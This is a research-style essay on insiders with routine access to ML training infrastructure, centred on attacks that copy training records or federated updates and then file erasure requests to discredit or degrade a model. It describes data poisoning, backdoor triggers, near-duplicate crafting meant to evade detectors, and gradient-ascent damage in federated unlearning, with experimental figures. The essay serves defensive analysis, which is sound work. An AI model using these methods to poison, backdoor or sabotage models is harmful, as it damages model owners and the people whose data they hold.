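# Internal adversaries with routine access to training infrastructure as a threat model for machine learning systems

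## Insiders, outsiders and the access an attack requires

Training infrastructure consists of the data stores, code, machines, simulated environments and deletion tools used to produce and update a machine learning model. Anyone who can change these can change how the model behaves. An internal adversary, or insider, is an attacker whose authorised role gives access to some part of this infrastructure. An external adversary, or outsider, has only the access that any customer or member of the public has. Insiders are hard to defend against because much of the access they need for an attack is routine, meaning that people use it in ordinary work and its use raises no alarm by itself.

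A hypothetical data engineer's job includes loading records into the training set of an image classifier. Using only the access her job gives her, she adds copies of a few thousand photographs already in the set, and the firm trains its model. Some months later, a friend of hers asks the firm to erase the copies, so the firm deletes them and retrains the model without them. Because the originals are still in the set, the new model handles the "erased" photographs as well as the old one did, and the engineer can accuse her employer of faking the deletion. *Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested several variants of this scheme.

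Whether the firm could have defended itself depends on the attacker. A threat model defines an attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and defences are judged against it. The engineer wants to make an accusation. She knows which records are in the training set, and she can add records to it and trigger a deletion through her friend.

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a "systematization of knowledge" survey, set out one of the early general threat models for machine learning. Its example is a network intrusion detection system. An internal adversary may have the detection model itself, while an eavesdropper sees only the traffic, so the internal adversary has far more information and is strictly stronger. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also sorts attacks by goal,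 capability and knowledge, and adds the stage of the system's life at which the attack occurs. In slides on the subject, Vassilev lists the capabilities as control over the training set, control of the model, control of the source code, and query access. Every customer has query access, whereas control of a firm's private source code probably requires a job, a contract or a theft. Control over the training set is less clearly limited to insiders, since an outsider can sometimes have a little of it.

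A more exact notation comes from Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a later survey under the same label. They write a threat model as a list of seven entries:

TM = (Obj, Role, Cap, Opt, K_M, I, K_D)

Obj is the attacker's objective, and Role is the attacker's part in producing the model. Cap indicates whether the attacker only looks at what the role makes visible ("honest-but-curious") or departs from the prescribed procedure ("malicious"). Opt indicates whether the attacker adjusts the attack to the model's outputs. K_M is the attacker's knowledge of the model, from none to its full parameters. I is the number of queries the attacker can send, and K_D is how much of the training data the attacker holds.

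Most of this is easy to fill in for the engineer. She prepares data, is malicious, does not adjust anything as she goes, needs no knowledge of the model's parameters, and holds part of the training data. The objective is harder to fill in because Duddu and colleagues list nine, including poisoning, model theft and several ways of inferring facts about the training data, but not discrediting an owner over a deletion. Their scheme allows additions, and describing this attack requires one.

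### Poisoning, backdoors and erasure

Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The crudest aim is to make the model perform worse. In one experiment, Duddu and colleagues poisoned an image classifier's training data at different rates. With no poison, the classifier correctly labelled 87.4 per cent of test images on CIFAR10, a standard collection with ten categories, and 62.2 per cent on CIFAR100, which has a hundred. At a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, accuracy fell to 78.2 and 33.7 per cent. Most of the drop had occurred by then, since a rate of 20 per cent lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 74.7 and 30.4 per cent.

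The share of the data that an attacker must control bears directly on who can carry out the attack. Papernot and colleagues recount a theoretical limit. If an attacker can corrupt a fraction β of the training data, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate of ε unless

β ≤ ε / (1 + ε)

For a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, ε is 0.1 and the attacker's share has to stay below about 9 per cent. Clumsy attacks need a larger share. In one early experiment that the survey describes, on a simple two-category classifier, an attacker who relabelled examples at random had to flip about 40 per cent of the labels to do damage; choosing the examples carefully reduced this to 30 per cent. An engineer with permission to write to the training set can reach such shares in an afternoon. A stranger who contributes one file to a very large collection usually cannot carry out attacks that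 depend on quantity.

A backdoor is a subtler use of poisoning. The attacker adds training examples that pair a particular pattern, the trigger, with the output the attacker wants, and the model learns to connect the two. For example, a classifier might read every road sign correctly unless it has a certain sticker, in which case the classifier reads it as a speed limit. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test will miss the backdoor. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs carrying the trigger on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Different people can plant and use a backdoor. An insider might plant it during training and a customer might trigger it a year later.

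Machine unlearning runs the other way. It covers any procedure meant to make a trained model behave as if certain data had never been part of its training. Ye and colleagues split the training set into the data to forget, D_u, and the data to keep, D_r:

D_train = D_u ∪ D_r

Given a model F trained on all of D_train, the task is to produce a model F_u free of the influence of D_u. The obvious method is to retrain from scratch on D_r alone. Researchers also use this as the standard for judging faster methods, which adjust the existing model and only approximate the result of retraining. The engineer used a loophole in the definition. Retraining removes the influence of the records in D_u, but if D_r holds identical records, their influence stays.

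Ye and colleagues trace the motive for the attack to data protection law, above all Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which sets out a right to erasure. An erasure request here asks a model owner to delete certain data and remove its influence from the trained model, and Ye and colleagues take the law to require both. The second requirement is their reading of the law, which they state as a premise. The engineer's accusation depends on it, because an owner who only had to delete the files would have done so and could prove it.

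Papernot and colleagues defined poisoning to include removing points from a training set as well as inserting and editing them. By that definition, an erasure request that leads to unlearning is a lawful, documented way for someone outside the training team to do what a poisoner does.

### Who touches a model on its way to the public

Duddu and colleagues name eight roles in the making and use of a model. Laid along the stages of the work, with deletion added as a final stage, they look like this:

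| Stage | Role | What the holder could do as an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Data owner, who shares data from the web, personal records or software repositories | Add poisoned records |
| Storage and preparation | Data provider, who turns raw data into training and test sets | Add poisoned records to the training set |
| Training code | Code provider, such as the maintainers of a software library | Insert malicious code |
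| Starting point | Model provider, who shares a design or an already trained model | Pass on a model with a backdoor |
| Training run | Model trainer | Tamper with the training settings |
| Evaluation and hand-over | Model owner | Tamper with the finished model |
| Deployment | Service provider | Serve a tampered model; infer facts about the training data |
| Use | Client | Infer facts about the training data; copy the model through queries |
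| Deletion | None | Not covered |

The roles describe functions and do not always correspond to employees. A data owner may be a hospital with a contract or a stranger who posted a photograph online. At a small firm, one person may prepare the data, run the training and own the result. Access also varies by role. Code and model providers typically have no access to the training data, while data owners and data providers cannot change the settings that govern the model's size and design. An attacker who holds two roles can therefore do things that neither role allows alone.

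The empty last row matters most for the engineer's scheme. Deletion involves at least three steps: someone requests it, someone decides whether the request is genuine, and someone runs the tool that removes the data and updates the model. Staff run the tool, and they may be able to remove records that nobody asked to remove, which is a much greater power than being able to fill in a request form.

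Papernot and colleagues also say little about storage. They observe that the confidentiality of data during training depends on the attacker's access to the machines that host the data and the model, call this a traditional access control problem and set it aside. Leaving that problem to other work was reasonable for a survey of learning algorithms, but access control is most of the subject when the attackers are insiders.

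### Who counts as an insider

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in *Defining Insider Threats*, defines an insider as anyone who has or once had knowledge of an organisation's resources or permission to use them. This includes former staff and people who know the organisation well but have no access to its files. CISA also counts harm through carelessness, such as losing a storage device. A threat model for deliberate attacks has to be narrower, covering only attackers who have a goal and whose authorised role gives them real access to the system.

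The clearest example of an insider is an employee, such as a data engineer, a researcher who edits training code, or someone who handles deletions. Each has access to different parts of the training infrastructure.

CISA describes contractors and suppliers as people whom an organisation has given some access to do their work, though they are not formal members of it. A labelling company that writes directly into a client's data store fits this description. The volunteer maintainers of a public software library are outsiders because the firm using it gave them no access, even though their code may run on every machine in the building. An attack through the library is therefore an outsider's attack.

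Federated learning creates a less familiar kind of insider. Several parties train one model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to each participant, which trains it further on its own data and sends back the change, called an update. The server then averages the updates, usually giving more weight to participants with more data. A participant is an insider by role, because the system authorises it to send updates. Ye and colleagues point out that a malicious participant needs only this standard upload function to attack. It cannot read the other parties' records or edit the server's code, but it receives the whole model in every round, which is more than many employees of an AI company would see.

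All three have legitimate access from the start. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (Elbasheer and Akinfaderin, 2025) contrasts this with the barriers that an outsider has to get past. To monitor people with routine access, the paper's detector learns normal behaviour from logs of users' activity and flags departures from it. In one test on synthetic logs, with five malicious users among 125, two versions of the detector caught all five and also flagged seven innocent users. The full set of logs behind that test has 3,995 innocent users, and at the same rate the detector would flag about 230 of them to find the five. Such a detector also has very little to flag when an engineer who loads records every week does so again.

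### The outsider with a stolen password

Someone who steals the engineer's login is still an outsider with no role at the firm. But the data store grants permissions to accounts, so the thief can add, edit or delete whatever the engineer can.

An engineer and a thief using the engineer's stolen account have the same access, but some defences work against only one of them. Background checks, an employment contract and the prospect of dismissal constrain the engineer but not the thief. A second login step stops many thieves, but the engineer can complete it. The thief may also know less than the engineer about which records matter and which changes colleagues would question. Some defences, such as requiring a second person to approve changes to the training set, work against both because they limit what the account can do, whoever is using it.

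Insiders and outsiders are hard to tell apart after an attack. Rex Booth, the security chief of the software firm SailPoint, said in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that malice, an honest mistake and a hijacked account look much alike once someone is using legitimate credentials. This is one executive's remark, not a measurement, but the logic is sound because the log shows the same account name in each case. Remote work probably makes the problem worse, since a firm that never sees its engineer in person has little but the account to go by. According to Infosecurity Magazine, CISA's updated guide to insider threats covers in more detail how remote and hybrid work change an organisation's control over access.

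The security industry uses "insider" loosely. Commentary in Security Magazine counts outsiders' takeovers of legitimate accounts as insider incidents and extends "insider" to machine accounts and AI agents, whereas CISA's definition refers to persons. Figures for insider incidents that follow the looser usage will include credential theft by outsiders. It is clearer to call the thief an outsider and say that the attack requires an insider's access.

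An attack should be classified by the least access needed to carry it out, which papers do not always make clear. For one of their attacks, Ye and colleagues suggest an internal attacker with regular access to the simulated environment that the attacker copies, but their example is an upload to a shared public repository, which requires no inside access. Whether the engineer's scheme needs an insider likewise depends on where the firm gets its data. If the firm trains only on records loaded by its own staff, the copies have to go in through an account like hers, but if it downloads a public dataset, an outsider can add the copies there and wait. After that, the attack needs only someone to fill in an erasure request and a firm willing to accept that the person has the right to have those records erased.

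## Copied training data followed by an erasure request

The data engineer's scheme has four steps, which Ye and colleagues tested on image classifiers:

1. The attacker chooses records that are already in the training set, the victim data D_V, and copies them. The copies are D_A.
2. The attacker adds D_A to the training set, and the owner trains a model F on D_train ∪ D_A.
3. The attacker asks the owner to erase D_A. The owner deletes the copies and produces an unlearned model, F_u.
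4. The attacker challenges the owner to prove that the influence of D_A is gone, knowing that D_V is still in the training set.

The attack harms the credibility of the classifier's owner and is not meant to damage the classifier itself. If the owner retrains from scratch, customers will notice no difference. The attack's success therefore depends largely on what counts as proof of erasure and who judges it. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, distinguishes the data owner who requests the removal, the model provider who carries it out and the auditor who checks the result. In some settings the data owner is also the auditor. Here the attacker has both roles and wants the check to fail.

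### Near-duplicates

An owner who compares files will find exact copies at once. Ye and colleagues therefore also made near-duplicates, altered copies that a classifier treats like the originals although their pixels differ. They used a feature extractor E, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers describing its content. For each original x_V, they looked for an altered copy x_A that makes this quantity as small as possible:

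‖E(x_A) − E(x_V)‖₁ − λ‖x_A − x_V‖₁

The bars mean "add up the absolute differences". The left-hand term is the difference in features, which must be small for the copy to affect training as the original does. The right-hand term is the difference in pixels, which must be large for the copy to look new, and λ sets the weight of this term. With λ at 0.1, a copy that differs by 2 in features and 50 in pixels scores 2 − 5 = −3. One that differs by 4 in features and 80 in pixels scores 4 − 8 = −4, so it counts as better even though its features are further from the original's. If λ is too large, the copies no longer affect training as the originals do.

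Ye and colleagues gave the owner a detector that compares features instead of pixels. Near-duplicates have similar features by design, so this detector should be hard to evade, but it found only about half of them. This may be partly because the attacker and the detector used different pretrained networks to extract features, and two images that are close by one network's measure can be further apart by another's.

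### Results on CIFAR10

The main experiments used a modest neural network and CIFAR10, a dataset of 60,000 small images. The attacker asked for 600 images to be erased, and the experiments tested three ways of doing this. The first was to retrain the model from scratch. The second, Fisher forgetting, adds random noise to the model's parameters, in amounts that depend on a statistical estimate of how much each parameter matters for the erased data. The third, relabelling, gives the erased images random wrong labels and trains the existing model a little further on them.

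The researchers tested each method on exact copies and near-duplicates, with and without the detector. At first, they assumed that an owner who detects copies refuses the erasure request. The detector caught every exact copy, so under this assumption those requests left the classifier unchanged.

To measure what remained after erasure, Ye and colleagues used a backdoor. They put a trigger into the images of D_A, and the same trigger into D_V, and counted how often the classifier still gave the trigger's target class. All figures are percentages:

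| Erasure method | Test accuracy | Trigger works on D_V | Trigger works on D_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 68.62 | 99.98 | 99.98 |
| Retraining from scratch | 69.65 | 99.96 | 99.96 |
| Fisher forgetting, exact copies | 68.64 | 99.98 | 99.98 |
| Fisher forgetting, near-duplicates | 69.01 | 100 | 99.78 |
| Relabelling, exact copies | 11.77 | 79.3 | 1.14 |
| Relabelling, near-duplicates | 11.34 | 99.98 | 9.34 |
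| Relabelling, near-duplicates, with detector | 12.88 | 99.9 | 6.68 |

After retraining, the trigger still worked on 99.96 per cent of the erased images. The figure was the same on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

Relabelling suppressed the trigger on the erased images but reduced the classifier's accuracy to about 12 per cent, barely above the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes. No firm would release a model that inaccurate. Even then, the trigger still worked on most of D_V.

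The relabelling figures for exact copies also have a problem. A fixed classifier gives the same answer for the same image, so if D_A and D_V held identical images with identical triggers, the trigger would work equally often on both. It worked on 79.3 per cent of one set and 1.14 per cent of the other. Either the sets were not identical when the researchers tested them, or the researchers scored them differently. Ye and colleagues do not explain the gap. Their accuracy figures for exact copies after Fisher forgetting show a similar gap, with the classifier right on 77.8 per cent of the copies and 94.8 per cent of the originals. I would not rely on these rows, but the retraining result is unaffected, as both of its figures are 99.96.

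Relabelling uses only the trained model and the erased images. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) proved limits on how closely any method with this restriction can match retraining. For example, suppose a model stores only the lowest blood pressure in its training data that a doctor labelled as high. If the owner erases the patient with that reading, the stored number should go up unless a second patient has the same reading. The number is the same in both cases before the erasure, so the model and the erased record are not enough to determine whether it should change. For simple threshold models of this kind, Radić and colleagues found that handling every possible deletion can require storing as much information as the entire dataset.

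The researchers put the trigger in both sets, so the 99.96 per cent result shows that 600 images with a trigger teach the classifier that trigger, whether or not the training data includes another 600, but not that a trigger found only in the erased images survives retraining. If only D_A had carried the trigger, nothing in the remaining data would have taught the classifier to respond to it, and the check would almost certainly have come out in the owner's favour.

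The photographs an attacker copies from strangers will not normally contain a trigger. The one realistic exception comes from work on dataset ownership, from which Ye and colleagues borrowed their check. In that work, people mark their own data so that they can later tell whether someone has trained on it. If the victim had marked D_V, the engineer's copies would carry the mark too, and the check would give the same result as in the experiment.

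### Why retraining changes so little

A toy classifier shows the arithmetic. It has one adjustable number, w, which is its score for the target class whenever an image carries the trigger. If w is above 0.5, the trigger works. Training picks the w that minimises

n(1 − w)² + 10w²

where n is the number of training images with the trigger. The left-hand part pulls w towards 1, and the right-hand part is a penalty that keeps w near zero when there are few examples. The minimum is at

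w = n / (n + 10)

With 600 originals and 600 copies, n is 1,200 and w is 1,200/1,210, or 0.992. Retraining without the copies lowers w to 600/610, or 0.984, which removes the 0.008 that the copies had added. But 0.984 is still far above 0.5, so the trigger still works on every image. If the originals are deleted too, n and w are both 0 and the trigger stops working. Deleting the copies and only half of the originals leaves w at 300/310, or 0.968, so a detector that finds half of the duplicates is little help.

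Removing the engineer's copies restored the original training set, so the retrained classifier is also the one the firm would have had if she had never copied anything, apart from random variation between training runs.

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, measured how many similar records it takes to produce this effect. They generated artificial datasets containing families of related data points, deleted one point, retrained, and compared the error on the deleted point with the error on ordinary test data. The median ratio was 0.326 when the deleted point had no relatives, 0.041 when one relative remained, and 0.020 when fifteen remained. The models predicted numerical values, so the size of the effect may not carry over to image classifiers. Still, one relative accounted for most of the drop,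 and the engineer's scheme leaves one original behind for every copy erased.

### The evidence without a trigger

Without a trigger, the attacker has to use ordinary accuracy as evidence. Classifiers are usually more accurate on images they trained on than on new ones. If F_u is more accurate on the erased images than on the test set, the attacker can present the difference as a sign that F_u retains information from the erased images.

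The owner can compare the model after erasure with a classifier that never trained on the erased images or copies of them. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues, 2026) provides such a classifier for CIFAR10, trained after removing 5,000 randomly chosen images from a training set of 40,000. It correctly classified 86.32 per cent of the removed images and 85.91 per cent of the test set. After a genuine erasure, a model's accuracy on the erased images should therefore be almost equal to its accuracy on the test set, and both can be high.

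Ye and colleagues' retrained classifiers did somewhat better on the erased images than this benchmark would predict. The table gives their results when the originals stayed in the training set. ResNet is a deeper standard network.

| Data and network | Images erased | Accuracy on erased images (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, small network | 600 | 72.2 | 67.8 | +4.4 |
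| CIFAR10, small network | 2,000 | 67.8 | 68.0 | −0.2 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet | 600 | 87.2 | 80.7 | +6.5 |
| SVHN, small network | 600 | 90.3 | 86.5 | +3.8 |
| SVHN, small network | 2,000 | 90.9 | 87.2 | +3.7 |
| SVHN, ResNet | 600 | 100 | 94.4 | +5.6 |

Ye and colleagues attribute the 4.4-point gap mainly to the originals still in the training set. This is plausible, and five of the six gaps are in the same direction. But with 600 images, an accuracy near 70 per cent has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and the paper does not report how much the results vary across repeated runs. When the researchers erased 2,000 images from CIFAR10, the gap disappeared. They describe those results as closely mirroring the results for 600 images, which is true of the overall pattern but not of the one comparison that the attacker's accusation depends on.

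However, an attacker may not need good statistics. They could truthfully say that the ResNet trained on SVHN still classifies every one of their erased pictures correctly. This accusation sounds damning, but less so to an audience that knows the same model also correctly classifies 94 per cent of pictures it has never trained on.

### Whether retraining failed

In these results, retraining removed D_A, but the behavioural check failed because it cannot distinguish D_A from D_V. Ye and colleagues describe the results as a failure of the "gold standard" of unlearning. That cannot be right on the usual definition, since retraining without the erased data is the result that other methods try to imitate.

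Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers have been using "unlearning" for two different goals. "Untraining" removes the effect of training on particular examples, and the standard for it is a model retrained without them. "Unlearning", in their narrower sense, removes everything the examples represent, such as a dangerous skill or an artistic style, including what the model learned from other examples of the same thing. They class users' requests to delete personal data as untraining. A properly untrained model may still classify the erased images correctly, because it can learn to do so from similar images.

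They also use an existing measure of how much a model depends on a single example x with label y:

mem(x) = Pr[F(x) = y, trained with x] − Pr[F(x) = y, trained without x]

A picture of a cat labeled "chair" scores high, since a model will call it a chair only if it has trained on that picture. A duplicated record scores close to zero because when one copy is removed, the other remains. The two probabilities are then nearly equal, and there is almost nothing for erasure to remove.

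Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Forgetting Similar Samples*. Three of them also worked on the earlier *Data Duplication*, which they criticise for relying on coarse accuracy measures, concentrating on images and offering no effective remedy. They hold that unlearning has always meant removing a record's complete influence. They argue that retraining falls short because similar records share their influence, so a model still trained on them depends indirectly on the erased one.

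Besides measuring accuracy, their experiments tried to reconstruct training pictures from image models before and after erasure. In one test on handwritten digits, they erased three target images by retraining. The reconstructions still closely resembled the targets when the training set held similar images, but no longer resembled them when it held none. For language models with between one and three billion parameters, they added paraphrases of a question and its answer to the training data, then erased the original with faster methods because retraining took too much compute. The models' answers were generally closer to the erased text than when no paraphrases had been added.

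The results are credible, but they do not settle what the owner owed the person who requested erasure. Xu and colleagues' formal argument shows that two similar records carry overlapping information about the model, which does not mean that one record depends on the other. If two strangers photograph the same bridge and one asks for her picture back, the other's picture was still not derived from hers.

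The strength of Xu and colleagues' objection depends on which record was made from the other. Suppose a patient asks a hospital to erase his file, and the training set also holds a paraphrase of it. The objection is strong here, because the paraphrase is still information about him, and he has good reason to say that the hospital has not fully met his request. In the engineer's case the objection is weak, because she made D_A from D_V. The originals contain nothing that came from the copies, so a request to erase the copies gives no reason to touch the originals.

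Making the model do badly on D_A to end the dispute would move it away from the result of retraining, which is the standard unlearning is supposed to meet. Polat and colleagues measure how far an unlearning method departs from retraining by a number ε, where no outcome may be more than e^ε times as likely under one as under the other. If retraining leaves an expected error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, raising it to 0.5 requires ε to be at least log 5, or about 1.6, which allows a fivefold difference in how likely an outcome is. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues also treat accuracy well below the retrained model's as an error.

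Checks on outputs can also mislead in the owner's favour. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes outputs that pass several tests of erasure even though the computation behind the original knowledge is intact. A dishonest owner could therefore pass a test that an honest one fails. Ye and colleagues cite Thudi and co-authors, who argue that unlearning has to be defined by the procedure the owner followed. In the engineer's case, the useful evidence would be a record of which files went into the retraining run and proof that D_V came from another source before her copies arrived. An independent auditor with access to the training set could confirm both, but an attacker acting as the auditor has no reason to accept either.

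### Refusing the request or removing the originals

Refusing to erase detected duplicates stops the attack in principle, but it also denies requests from honest people whose data happens to appear in a collection twice. Duplicates are common even without an attacker. *LoTUS* (2025) found identical images under different file names in MUFAC, a dataset for testing unlearning, including images that appeared both among the records to erase and among those to keep.

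Ye and colleagues tried two alternatives. In the first, the owner unlearns the copies and any originals that the detector finds. In the second, the owner removes those originals from the training set and unlearns only the copies. The two are equivalent for an owner who retrains from scratch, because both leave the same data to train on. The two alternatives gave almost identical results.

When the detector found about half of the duplicates, the retrained classifier was right on 75.9 per cent of the erased images and 68.8 per cent of the test set, so the attacker could still point to a gap. Assuming a perfect detector, which no one has, accuracy fell to 69.5 per cent on the erased images, against 67.7 per cent on the test set. If there were again 600 erased images, this 1.8-point gap would be within the range of chance and would not support the accusation. The comparison is somewhat noisy,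 since accuracy on the erased images was higher with half of the originals gone (75.9 per cent) than in the earlier experiment with all of them present (72.2 per cent).

The faster methods did badly even with perfect detection. Fisher forgetting barely changed accuracy on the erased images, which fell from 84.1 to 83.9 per cent. Relabelling followed by further training on the remaining data gave 75.6 per cent, ten points above the test accuracy. Duplicates cannot explain these results, because the owner had dealt with all of them. An attacker would not need to copy anything if the owner used these methods, because an ordinary erasure request for ordinary images would be enough to show that the erasure had not worked. Copying therefore helps an attacker most against an owner who retrains from scratch, which Ye and colleagues say is rare in practice because of the cost.

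An attacker who can copy someone's records and then request erasure can harm the victim by getting the owner to delete the original records too. Deleting 600 ordinary pictures barely affected test accuracy on CIFAR10, but a classifier could become unable to recognise a rare road sign if the only 600 pictures of it were deleted.

### What an insider adds

Ye and colleagues assume the attacker can add records to the training set and do not examine how the attacker gained this ability. In their example for image data, an outsider puts copies into a public dataset and uploads it to GitHub or Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and data.

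Private data is different, mainly because the engineer can see D_V. He can open the training set and choose what to copy, while an outsider cannot copy records he has never seen. If the firm trains on its customers' uploads, however, an outsider may be able to supply the originals himself, submit the same pictures again from another account, and ask the firm to erase one batch. The attack would then need only two customer accounts, although the firm could reasonably ask why both batches came from the same person.

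The engineer can also read the loading records to confirm that her copies reached the model. She may know whether the firm runs a duplicate detector and what it detects, and whether the firm answers erasure requests by retraining or by some faster method. An outsider has to guess at all of this. A firm may never download the dataset he uploads, or may filter out half of its files, and he could end up demanding the erasure of data that the model never trained on.

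Being an insider is less useful once the copies are in place. The right to erasure belongs to the person the data concerns, and copying a stranger's photograph does not transfer it, so the engineer's friend has to make a false claim, which a firm that checks identities may catch. An outsider who uploaded pictures of himself has a much stronger claim. The engineer is also easier to trace if the firm keeps records that she cannot edit, because they would show her account adding 600 images that match 600 already in the data store. Those records would help the firm answer the accusation.

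Ye and colleagues began their experiments with the copies already in the training set, so their results cover only what happens after an attacker has put them there. They did not measure how often an outsider's upload would reach the training set, or how often a firm would notice an employee loading the same pictures twice.

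## Copied model updates and copied training environments

The engineer's copies left the image classifier about as accurate as before. Ye and colleagues also tested two attacks meant to make a model worse. In one, a participant in federated learning sends the shared model back as its own update, then asks to have its contribution removed. In the other, the attacker copies a simulated environment used to train a software agent, then asks the owner to erase the copy.

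### A client that returns the model it received

Participants in federated learning are also called clients. If client i returns the model w_i at the end of a round, the server's weighted average is

w_new = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_N w_N

Here p_i is client i's share of all the training examples. Suppose three hospitals hold equal amounts of data and train a model with one parameter, currently 10. Two train honestly and return 13 and 14. The third returns 10 without training, so its update is zero. The new value is 37/3, or about 12.33, whereas the two honest hospitals alone would have produced 13.5, so the third hospital has slowed the training.

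The attacking client uploads a copy of the shared model in every round and asks to be forgotten after the last one. Ye and colleagues reason that erasing these uploads therefore amounts to erasing the shared model. This does not hold for erasure in general. The client's updates were all zero, so a method that removed exactly what the client had contributed would remove almost nothing, and any damage has to come from the unlearning method.

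### Why gradient ascent damages the shared model

Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on the training examples. To make the model forget a client, gradient ascent instead adjusts the parameters to raise the loss on that client's data.

Common loss functions have no upper limit, so gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. Suppose a model has one parameter w, a loss of (w − 5)² and a step size of 0.1, and training leaves w at 5.1. Each ascent step multiplies the distance from 5 by 1.2, so the distance grows from 0.1 to 3.8 after 20 steps and to about 147 after 40. If the other clients' data are similar, 5 was the best value for them too, and the model is now useless to everyone. Similarly, a model pushed to misread one client's handwritten digits will misread the other clients'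 digits.

In *Federated Unlearning* (2022), Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues proposed the version of gradient ascent that Ye and colleagues cite. They anticipated this problem, warning that plain ascent is likely to produce something like a random model. In their version, the leaving client runs the ascent itself, starting from an estimate of the other clients' average model, and must stay within a fixed distance of that estimate. The remaining clients then train for a few more rounds to repair the resulting model. One test used five clients and MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The leaving client had put a backdoor trigger into 66 per cent of its images. After the ascent and one repair round, the shared model classified 95.3 per cent of clean digits correctly, and the trigger worked on only 11.38 per cent of the images carrying it.

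Ye and colleagues obtained far worse results when the leaving client had been copying. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The FaceScrub dataset used here contains photographs of the faces of 526 people.

| Data and network | Before erasure | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Near-duplicates, with detector | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 98.18 | 18.46 | 39.38 | 43.1 | 97.82 |
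| CIFAR10, small network | 62.77 | 10.01 | 9.98 | 10.24 | 58.75 |
| FaceScrub, small network | 88.87 | 17.42 | 35.73 | 40.25 | 86.78 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet | 83.56 | 21.54 | 46.45 | 45.21 | 75.42 |

One client's request reduced accuracy on MNIST from 98.18 to 18.46 per cent. A second client added little, as accuracy was 16.25 per cent when two left. Retraining without the copying client defeats this attack, keeping accuracy at 97.82 per cent, whereas with images retraining had given the attacker grounds for complaint.

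A server can spot exact copies by comparing each upload with the model it has just sent out. When the server refused to erase exact copies, accuracy on MNIST stayed at 98.11 per cent. The near-duplicates are models with different parameters that behave like the shared one. To make one, the client starts from random parameters and trains its model w_A to minimise

‖w(x) − w_A(x)‖₁ + (the same difference at two inner layers) − λ‖w − w_A‖₁

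The first two terms make the client's model imitate the shared model's outputs and some of its internal workings. The last term pushes the two models' parameters apart, which is possible because different parameters can compute the same function. For example, multiplying an input by 1 and then by 4 gives the same result as multiplying it by 4 and then by 1.

However, the average of those two models multiplies by 2.5 twice, or by 6.25 overall instead of 4. Near-duplicates could therefore damage the shared model during training, before anyone asks for erasure. Ye and colleagues give only one accuracy figure per experiment for the model before erasure, so it is unclear whether this happened.

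### How far to trust the federated results

The experiments lack an important control, because Ye and colleagues do not report how much gradient ascent lowers accuracy when an honest client leaves. Without that figure, we cannot tell how much of the fall to 18.46 per cent came from the copying and how much from the unlearning method. The gap between exact copies and near-duplicates on MNIST suggests that the uploads made some difference, but there was no gap on CIFAR10 with the small network.

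Ye and colleagues also do not state how many clients took part or whether the remaining clients ran any repair rounds. Halimi and colleagues reached 95.3 per cent after one such round, so Ye and colleagues most likely got 18.46 per cent because they measured accuracy before any repair or left out the limit on distance.

Halimi and colleagues' procedure, followed as written, should do very little when the client has sent exact copies. It stops once the model is within a set distance of the client's last upload, which for a copying client is the shared model from the previous round. If the shared model had nearly stopped changing by then, the ascent would start close to the upload and stop after one step. That step can move the model by at most 0.05, and the stopping distances that Halimi and colleagues tried ranged from 2 to 6.

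The results on the copying client's own data are also odd. The MNIST model classified 98.6 per cent of the client's images correctly before erasure but only 14.84 per cent after retraining without the client, although it still classified 97.82 per cent of the test digits correctly. Ye and colleagues attribute the drop to the absence of the client's data from the retraining. But a client that only returned the shared model would have added nothing from its own data, so leaving it out should have changed little. Either the client's images were very unlike the others, or the client did more than copy. On CIFAR10, accuracy on the client's data fell from 52.56 to 44.72 per cent, which is closer to what would be expected if the client only copied.

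The result also depends on the unlearning method. *Federated Unlearning Made Practical* (2025) replaces gradient ascent with an ordinary training update from the leaving client. The server reverses the update's sign and applies it, then resumes normal training. A client that returns the shared model unchanged would send an update of zero, so reversing its sign would have no effect.

A malicious client need not follow either procedure honestly. In Halimi and colleagues' method, the server starts the repair rounds from whatever model the leaving client sends back, so the client could send random parameters without having copied anything beforehand.

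### Participants as insiders

*Threats to Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and Yang, 2020) classifies the server and the participants as insiders, and eavesdroppers on the connection and users of the finished model as outsiders. *Towards Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks* (2018) had already defined an insider attack as one launched by a participant in a federated system. The attack it described aimed to find out whose data the other participants had trained on. According to *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022), insiders may change how the model behaves, while outsiders can usually only infer information about the data or the model.

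Under this division, the copying client is an insider, but how it joined matters. Lyu and colleagues distinguish federations of businesses, which have a handful of participants that train often, from consumer federations, which have thousands or millions. A hospital joins the first kind by agreement with the other participants. To join the second kind, a person may only need to install an app, such as Google's Gboard keyboard. The copying attack therefore requires at least an insider in a hospital consortium, while any customer could carry it out in a consumer app.

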